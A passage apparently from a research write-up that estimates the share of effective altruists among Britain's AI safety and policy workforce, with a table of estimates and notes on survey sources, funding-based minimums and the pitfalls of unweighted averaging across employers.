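| Safety and policy staff at AI companies | – | – | – | – |
| Universities | – | – | – | – |
| General think tanks | – | – | – | – |
| Officials outside AISI | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone outside the dedicated organisations | 3% to 22% (very weak) | – | – | – |
| Everyone (broad count) | 8% to 32% (weak) | – | At least 5% (fair) | At least 5% (fair) |

The self-description figures come from the EA Survey, which also accepts people with looser ties, so applying the label strictly would lower them. The 3% to 22% range comes from subtracting the 87 people assumed for the dedicated organisations from the 145 and combining the errors as before. It depends heavily on that assumption.

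The only figure for how people entered the field is Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey result, corrected for the likely over-representation of people from EA. The survey was worldwide, so it is weak evidence about staff in Britain.

The funding figures are minimums. They count only the staff of GovAI and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which have both had money from Coefficient Giving. Together they employ about 50 people, a third of the roughly 150 staff at dedicated organisations other than AISI. The true figure is surely higher, since Apollo's founder had an EA grant and others at Apollo or AISI have probably done funded fellowships. The same minimums apply to the any-tie measure.

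The table omits the careers of AISI's seven senior figures and Ben West's impression of trust and safety teams because they don't provide enough evidence for even a "very weak" rating.

Averages can hide large differences between these employers. If 29% of the people at dedicated organisations are effective altruists, and 9% of everyone else, the broad share of 15% describes neither group. Averaging the employers' shares without weighting them by size would be more misleading. If ten charities had 10 staff each, 80% of them effective altruists, and three companies had 110 safety staff in total, 20% of them effective altruists, the average share per employer would be 66%. But only 49% of the staff would be effective altruists, because the average gives each small charity the same weight as each larger company.

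The narrow share has the same problem, because AISI accounts for about half of the narrow count. A share of 29% could mean that effective altruists make up 10% of AISI's staff and 48% of the staff elsewhere, or 25% and 33%. A critic of the government would find the second case much more troubling.
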